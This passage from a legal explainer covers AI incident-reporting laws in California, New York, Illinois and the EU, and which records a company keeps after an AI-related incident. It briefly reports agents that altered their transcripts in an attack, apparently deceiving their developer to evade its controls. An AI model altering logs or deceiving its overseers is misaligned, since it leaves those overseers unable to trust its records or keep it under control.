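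Few of the events in the earlier sections would count as critical incidents. One kind of critical incident is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain types. These include an AI acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if done by a human. The legislature used the same comparison as Uthmeier and Ohm, but only to decide what a company must disclose, and no state of mind is needed for that. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are far below the 50-death threshold, and the messages to R are not covered.

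The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but it might still be reportable under a provision on models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that altered their transcripts may meet these conditions. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about the risk, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the attack did not qualify.

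New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same date.

The EU's definition is wider. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and a single death to which the AI contributed indirectly can qualify. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, gives companies ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. It also asks them to keep incident records for at least five years. A suicide like Adam Raine's could therefore be reportable in Europe but not in California, where he lived.

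An incident report gives investigators a date by which the company knew about the incident. However, police may not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

### What to freeze after an incident

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warns companies about the risk of "expansive preservation demands". The best protection against an order to keep everything is to have kept the right things promptly. For a deployer in the United States, some of this is a legal duty:

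- the records of any account named in a police preservation request, including deleted chats that are still on the company's systems;
- material reported to NCMEC, with the request, the uploaded files and the account details that explain it;
- once the company should expect a lawsuit, the relevant chats, safety flags, reviewers' notes and staff messages, which usually means switching off automatic deletion for them.

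The rest is good practice, unless an expected lawsuit or investigation makes it relevant evidence, in which case it becomes a duty too:

- the system prompt, filter settings and stored memories that applied at the time of the disputed reply;
- the exact model version and the software needed to run it;
- for an agent, its instructions, its transcripts and a copy of the environment, made before anyone repairs it (OpenAI's repair in July wiped the agents' message board);
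- a second copy of the logs where no agent can alter it;
- the names of the people who received each alert, what they decided and why, including any decision not to call the police;
- a prompt notice to the developer or any other company that holds part of the record.

A company should restrict access to the frozen material, as OpenAI did with the deleted chats, since a child's conversations can be preserved without many people reading them. American law requires companies to store reported images of abuse securely, and a small firm elsewhere should ask the police before making any extra copy of such images.

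### What the rules do not reach

Under a zero-retention contract, the AI provider may have no records to preserve. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to insist that OpenAI keep no copy of their requests, but a companion app could use the same kind of contract. The only records would then be the deployer's own and whatever is on the user's phone. If the deployer stores nothing either, a parent who deletes the app may destroy the last copy. Legislators could require services aimed at children to keep conversations for a month or two, but this would create a large store of children's private conversations that could be stolen.

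When people run a model at home, as Anderegg allegedly did, police depend on finding the computer. Programs for text conversations may save nothing, but several popular programs for Stable Diffusion write the user's request into the image file, where it can survive even if the suspect has cleared his history.

None of the laws in the table expressly requires a company to keep an old model. Storing a model, which is a fixed set of files, costs little and exposes far less private information than storing everyone's chats. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI can ask whether the company still has GPT-4o's files and the software to run them, and the judge can order it to keep both until the cases end.
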